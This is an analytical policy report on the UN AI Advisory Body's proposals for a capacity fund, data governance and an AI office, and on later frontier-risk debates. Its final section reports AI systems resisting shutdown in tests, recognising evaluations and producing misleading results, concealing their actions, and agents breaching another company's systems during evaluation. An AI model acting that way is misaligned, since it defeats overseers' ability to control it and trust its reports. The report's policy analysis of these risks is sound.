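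- Donor governments could make binding pledges over many years, and a treasury manager could sell bonds against them to raise cash at once. The vaccine alliance Gavi has used this method. It brings spending forward but still needs donors.
- Creditors could cancel debts if the borrower spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

In February 2026, Guterres was still calling for the fund's creation. "Our target is $3 billion," he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, adding that this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In the same speech, he thanked Member States for responding to his call for a capacity network (South Asian Herald, 2026). No pledges to the fund appear to have followed by late 2026. Countries still showed interest, with delegations from 163 of them attending the Geneva Dialogue in July, where AI divides were a recurring theme,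 according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The UN has a smaller fund for digital cooperation. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (Hassfurter, Lau and Karalasingam, 2026) reported that the fund had total commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026. Guterres's target is about 350 times as large. The donors are nine governments and three philanthropic organisations, with no technology companies. The fund supports AI governance, digital public infrastructure and open-source software, among other things, but has no separate programme for AI capacity-building.

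The Advisory Body appealed to fairness and shared interest, and compared the fund to climate finance, in which richer countries help poorer ones tackle a common problem (paragraphs 158 and 163). The comparison is loose because emissions anywhere warm the donor's own climate, whereas a rich country loses little directly when another lacks compute. Guterres called the spending an investment, because countries with AI capacity become new markets (paragraph 60). This argument is stronger for companies, which he suggested could offer services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent (paragraph 57).

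Companies therefore have more reason to give credits for their own cloud services than to give cash. Credits would help the farming team now but might later tie it to the donor's platform. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to reduce the concentration of power in a few technology companies (paragraph 158), and its safeguard was independent oversight of contributions (paragraph 165). A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that the Advisory Body's approach draws attention away from where data centres are, which laws govern them and who controls them. Time-sharing on existing machines would not change any of this.

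Other funders are going ahead separately. According to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026), the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. Regional money can reach people sooner than a global fund that has not been set up, but it covers countries unevenly. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General found that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might miss out on recently announced schemes (paragraph 31). He also warned of duplication and competition among funds, and proposed a platform where funders could coordinate (paragraphs 33 and 53 to 55).

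### The data framework

Even with a trainer and a computer, the farming team would need recordings of the language, farmers' questions, and local soil and weather records. The UN AI Advisory Body described the market for AI training data as "something of a 'wild west'" in which developers take what they can or sign exclusive contracts (paragraph 169). It proposed a framework of common definitions and principles that governments and other participants could add practical tools to, one at a time.

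Three of these tools would help the team. Provenance standards would record where each recording came from and on what terms. A data trust would let farmers keep their legal rights while handing control of access to trustees, who would enforce conditions the farmers had set, such as free use for public advice but no resale to seed companies. A trust would help because data rights mostly let people block a use and are hard for a group to exercise together (box 14). A model contract would help the team obtain weather records from abroad without negotiating every clause from scratch.

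The Advisory Body suggested that the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws on electronic commerce, could start the process. The results would not need to be binding (paragraph 170). That makes agreement easier, but voluntary contracts mainly help parties who already want to share. A large developer with exclusive access to valuable data has no obvious reason to sign. The Advisory Body answered that only global action could stop countries from competing to offer the loosest rules (paragraph 176), but model contracts alone would not stop them.

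Governments chose a different and broader process. In paragraph 48 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*, they asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance. The group, which has 27 state and 27 non-state members, met for the sixth time in June 2026 to discuss a first draft of its progress report, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). The report was due at the General Assembly session that began in September.

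The working group's equal split between states and others fits the Advisory Body's wish for a process with many kinds of participants. Its remit is data governance "as relevant for development", so AI training data is only one of its subjects. The draft does recognise that AI systems depend on the quality and provenance of data, as the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data noted in a brief on where members could add material on AI. In its submission to the group, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies cited the Advisory Body's final report and drew on its own work on data commons, which included consultations in Bangalore and Pretoria. The group can recommend principles and arrangements, but others would have to draft the contracts and set up the trusts.

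### The AI office

The final recommendation was a small office in the UN Secretariat, with some staff lent by UN agencies. The Advisory Body called it the "glue" for the other six mechanisms. It would support the panel and dialogue, help start the exchange and network, and coordinate the UN's work on AI, but it would have no power to inspect or enforce. One office would cost less than separate secretariats for each mechanism (paragraph 183), and reporting directly to the Secretary-General would keep it from belonging to any one agency.

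CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* explains that the General Assembly turned the technology envoy's office into ODET on 24 December 2024, following a request in the Compact. ODET promotes digital cooperation, hosts policy discussions, advises senior UN officials, coordinates across the UN system and follows up on the Compact. These tasks resemble those of the proposed AI office, which the General Assembly did not create, but they cover all digital technology. Gill, the former technology envoy, runs ODET.

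Box 15 lists tasks for the AI office's first year, and ODET has been involved in most of the main ones.

| First-year task in box 15 | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help recruit the scientific panel | ODET reviewed candidates with ITU and UNESCO |
| Service the policy dialogue | A joint secretariat does this; the UN's digital cooperation fund seeks money for delegates' travel |
| Support the standards exchange | ITU, ISO and IEC built a database |
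| Design the capacity network | Saudi Arabia and Kenya led, with support from ODET |
| Design the global fund and finance projects within six months of its creation | ODET led the work on financing options; the fund is still a proposal |

The Advisory Body also wanted the office to publish an annual list of investment priorities, prepare a classification of global governance risks and report to Member States every quarter. It suggested that the dialogue start with risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different jurisdictions.

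ODET's resources are modest. For 2025, Guterres requested about $3.3 million from the regular budget for all work arising from the Compact, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The committee advised against ten new posts for ODET, including two in policy research, because it thought converting existing posts would be enough to start with. It also asked for a map of the UN's existing coordination bodies to avoid overlap. CADE reported that the General Assembly's budget committee followed this advice.

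Guterres included more money for ODET in his original budget proposal for 2026. He then had to revise the whole budget during the UN's financial crisis, and in September 2025 he proposed 15.1 per cent less money and 18.8 per cent fewer posts than in 2025, IISD reported. Those percentages apply to the regular budget as a whole, so ODET's own share may have changed by more or less. The General Assembly adopted a budget with deep cuts at the end of December. With such a broad remit, ODET has little room to hire AI specialists, and it depends partly on donors for projects.

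The committee's worry about overlap has some basis. The UN has had an inter-agency working group on AI since 2020, and it now includes more than 50 UN bodies, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. The group exchanges information, aligns policy and helps agencies cooperate on capacity-building. The Advisory Body answered that its office would draw first on existing UN resources (paragraph 186) and leave work to others where they were better placed to do it (paragraph 188).

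ODET has since moved beyond coordination. In September 2026 it launched a "Blueprint for National AI Strategies", an interactive platform that guides a government from an initial mandate to an adopted, costed strategy (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, 2026). Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with the question of how to get compute with limited energy and water. This is the kind of practical help the Advisory Body wanted poorer countries to have, but UNDP and UNESCO already help governments with AI assessments and strategies. The objection about duplication therefore applies more strongly to ODET's new work than to the small coordinating office in the final report.

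## Frontier risks, the agency not proposed, and the safety community's response

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed an AI office with no power to inspect or enforce. It considered an international agency with those powers but decided against one because the body was focusing on near-term risks and saw little demand among governments. Two years later, the UN's scientists reported that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI.

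### Who is vulnerable, and how soon

The Advisory Body called listing every AI risk "a fool's errand" (paragraph 20) because AI and its uses change too fast. It grouped risks by who or what they could harm: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment (box 4). The entries range from unfair trials to unstable financial systems, and the economic group includes using AI too little as well as too much.

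Starting from a vulnerable group helps governments decide on more specific measures. A ministry cannot tell from a heading such as "risk to safety" whom to protect or whom to hold accountable (paragraph 26). For children, "Governing AI for Humanity" suggests mandatory impact assessments and a right to disengage from AI (box 5).

Focusing on who is most vulnerable works less well for a hazard that threatens everyone. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, governments would mainly need to know what the system could do, who was running it and how to stop it. Knowing which groups were most vulnerable would help them less. Box 4 mentions "loss of human autonomy", conflict escalation and AI's interaction with nuclear and biological systems, but has no entry for loss of control.

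In paragraph 190, the Advisory Body reported that some of the people it consulted feared human extinction from AI. The matching passage in the summary links to a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, signed that statement. The Advisory Body replied that it did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely (paragraph lxv), and that it had focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science" (paragraph 191). Uncertainty is a good reason not to predict a catastrophe but a weaker reason not to plan for one, since governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when they will come.

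The Advisory Body took the problem of control seriously when it argued for global governance. It wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution" (paragraph 42), but it made no separate recommendation about control.

The Advisory Body was much firmer on autonomous weapons. Box 3 states that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and calls for clear red lines (outright prohibitions) on unlawful uses such as letting AI select and engage targets autonomously. The Advisory Body counted 120 Member States in favour of a new treaty and urged governments to finish negotiating it by 2026. It also wanted controls to keep powerful AI systems away from criminal and terrorist groups. Prohibitions are easier to write for weapons, because humanitarian law already governs them and a treaty can describe the forbidden act, whereas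 there is no agreed test for whether a general-purpose AI system is controllable. Governments later excluded military AI from the mandates of both the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so neither can follow up on the Advisory Body's clearest demand.

### What the risk survey can show

The May 2024 survey had the same near-term focus. The technology envoy's office, acting on the Advisory Body's behalf, asked the 348 respondents how concerned they were that AI harms would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned.

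| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of control over agents | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The last two areas ranked lowest of the 14 in the survey. This does not show that experts would advise governments to deal with disinformation first and leave loss of control for later, because the question covered only the period to the end of 2025. A researcher who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI by 2035, but almost none by the end of 2025, could honestly tick "not concerned" and still consider it the most important risk on the list. Disinformation was already widespread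 in 2024, so respondents needed only to expect more of it to report concern.

The 18 months ended in November 2025, and the incident that led the UN Scientific Panel to write about loss of control began in May 2026. Respondents could therefore have judged that period correctly and still given governments no guidance about the following year. However, among those very concerned about unintended harms, one in six did name agentic systems, which plan and act with little supervision, as a trend likely to have surprising or significant effects on risk (paragraph 23).

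Respondents from outside the UN's Western group rated their concern about unintended autonomous actions at 3.28 out of 5, against 2.95 for those inside it, one of the largest regional gaps in the survey. Both scores are close to "somewhat concerned", and the sample does not represent all experts. Still, the result suggests that people outside rich countries also worry about losing control of AI.

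### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The terms of reference allowed the Advisory Body to design a new agency, but it said the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far" and that Member States had little interest in an expensive organisation (paragraph 181). It preferred what the UN could realistically achieve within a year (paragraph 182). Some of those it consulted had also argued that treaty obligations would have to exist before they could be enforced (paragraph 50).

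The point about treaties is weaker than it looks, because an agency can start with technical work and receive stronger powers later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most of them to accept its inspections. The point about political appetite has held up better. The United States voted against appointing the members of a panel that was only advisory, so it was very unlikely to accept inspectors.

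The Advisory Body also compared AI with other fields that have international institutions (paragraphs 199 to 204 and box 16).

| Model | What it offers | Where the comparison fails, according to the Advisory Body |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections, and help with peaceful nuclear technology for states that accept limits | Nuclear materials are specific and mostly under state control; AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide |
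| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Shared money, talent and equipment | AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics |
| UN aviation and shipping agencies | International safety standards that national regulators apply | Civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are hard to separate |
| Financial Stability Board and Financial Action Task Force | Warnings about systemic risk; peer review and pressure on reputations, without a treaty | No specific limit given |

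The comparison with nuclear energy fits frontier AI better than the Advisory Body allowed. The body itself wrote that the most advanced systems are becoming more expensive even as any given system gets cheaper (note 14), and it called access to high-performance chips a formidable barrier (paragraph 135). An inspector could therefore look for large training runs, which need many scarce chips. After training, however, anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it with far less equipment. International monitoring of frontier systems would be more practical during training than after copies have spread.

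In Box 16, the Advisory Body warns against spending too long on which institution AI most resembles, and recommends starting from the functions that AI governance needs. It lists broad functions for a possible agency: setting safety norms, monitoring systems that could threaten international peace, investigating incidents, verifying that states meet their obligations, coordinating emergency responses and promoting peaceful uses (paragraph 209).

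### Waiting for a threshold

Governments should reconsider an agency, the Advisory Body suggested, if certain signs appeared (paragraph 207):

- the prospect of someone developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- indications of "superintelligence", which the Advisory Body said was absent from the systems of 2024

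Yet the report warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, AI's speed, autonomy and opacity could make any response too late (paragraph 206). It proposed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue so that the world "is not surprised". The scientific panel would commission research on the thresholds for its quarterly digests, and governments would use the dialogue to share information about incidents (paragraph 208).

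These positions are consistent. Governments can decline to create an agency now, monitor the risks, and start setting one up when the risks reach a threshold well short of serious harm. This plan works if someone does the monitoring, the threshold is clear, and the agency can be set up before serious harm occurs.

The Advisory Body's plan has trouble with each of these conditions. Governments dropped the quarterly digests and the incident sharing, although the UN Scientific Panel can still write about the thresholds in a thematic brief. The thresholds are unclear because the Advisory Body defined neither "uncontrollable" nor "superintelligence" and appointed nobody to decide when a system had reached either. A strict reader could even argue that the first threshold had already been met in 2024, given the discussion of control in paragraph 42. Setting up the institutions would also be slow.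 The interim report estimated that verification and enforcement would each take more than three years to set up. In the Advisory Body's own example of chemical weapons (paragraph 196), the Hague Convention came in 1899 and a full treaty only in 1993.

The main defence of waiting is that a premature proposal could have failed and caused the scientific panel to fail too. This is plausible, given how much governments weakened even the modest proposals. But the Advisory Body could have prepared for a later decision without creating an agency, for example by drafting its statute or naming who would judge the thresholds. It writes in the summary that the calculations about a stronger institution "may change" if risks become more acute (paragraph lxvi), and in paragraph 192 that they "will change", but it doesn't set out a procedure for changing them in either passage.

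### Safety researchers, their critics and red lines

In the consultation, the Global Priorities Institute asked for more attention to existential risk, while AlgorithmWatch objected to the term "existential threat". The final report's coverage was largely what AlgorithmWatch wanted, with a few paragraphs on extreme risk and no recommendation. But AlgorithmWatch, like many who worry about extreme risks, had also wanted stronger powers over companies, and the report did not propose an institution that could use them.

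The Advisory Body's members had different concerns about AI. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Abeba Birhane is known for research on racist and other harmful content in the data used to train AI. A text that most of such a group could accept was always likely to mention extinction without building a plan around it, so it is not evidence of either member's own view of that risk.

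Other governance researchers were more concerned with how to divide the scientific work. In August 2024, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School proposed two tracks. The UN would lead a broad assessment involving all regions, while independent scientists would keep producing a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI. Those scientists could then work quickly and in technical detail without involving every government. The final report left room for such a division by recommending that the proposed panel build on existing research, including the British-commissioned report on advanced AI. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, which makes coordination easier but gives him unusual influence over both.

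Calls for red lines have gone furthest beyond what the final report proposed. The Advisory Body wrote only that AI research might "one day" need prohibitions like those on human cloning (paragraph 197), and that these would need worldwide support and monitoring to work (note 14). It thought states might accept such prohibitions more readily as part of a bargain that also gave states a share in AI research and its benefits (paragraph 205).

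The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for much faster action, urging governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, who later became the UN Scientific Panel's other co-chair, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio and ten Nobel laureates. The call gave examples of what might be prohibited, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval. It left the exact prohibitions to governments, which made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the negotiation. As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement. Both co-chairs of the UN Scientific Panel supported the call, but the panel cannot recommend an agreement because its reports must not prescribe policy.

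### What the UN Scientific Panel found

The panel's July 2026 report gives extreme risks more prominence than the Advisory Body did. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which weakens the evidence regulators would use to judge whether a system is safe.

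The panel still covered nearer harms, including sexual deepfakes, mental health and the concentration of wealth, and noted that many harms fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged. A single report can therefore consider both vulnerable groups and loss of control. Like the Advisory Body's reports, the panel's report reflects broad agreement among its members rather than unanimity.

At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News reported. He had avoided talk of doomsday when he launched the Advisory Body in 2023. Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The same day, ITU and a group of political and technology leaders announced the AI for Good Global Commission, another forum in a field the Advisory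 Body already considered fragmented. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's President Paul Kagame and Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff.

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached systems belonging to Hugging Face. The brief defines loss of control as people's inability to dependably steer, limit or shut off an autonomous AI system. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. It was more concerned that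 current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

In its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. But it found that stopping the agents in one incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

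Of the Advisory Body's three thresholds, the prospect of uncontrollable systems now looks closest to being met. A panel of 40 scientists has reported that reliable methods of control do not exist for highly autonomous systems. A government could fairly object that people did stop the agents, and that better cybersecurity might have prevented the breach without a new agency, but the threshold requires only the prospect of uncontrollable systems. The incident did not involve an untraceable system, since investigators traced the agents to OpenAI. Whether any system shows signs of superintelligence cannot be settled without a definition, and the Advisory Body's assurance that none did applied to the systems of 2024.

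The time available also looks shorter than it did in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for three years, the minimum time the interim report allowed for setting up verification or enforcement, the tasks would become roughly 35 to 500 times as long. The ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make AI systems harder to control, but an agency designed for today's systems would have to oversee much more capable ones by the time it opened.

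Sharing information about incidents would be quicker to set up than an agency. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, and that failures can cross borders. Governments could return to the Advisory Body's proposal for voluntary incident sharing at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, when they will have the panel's next annual report.
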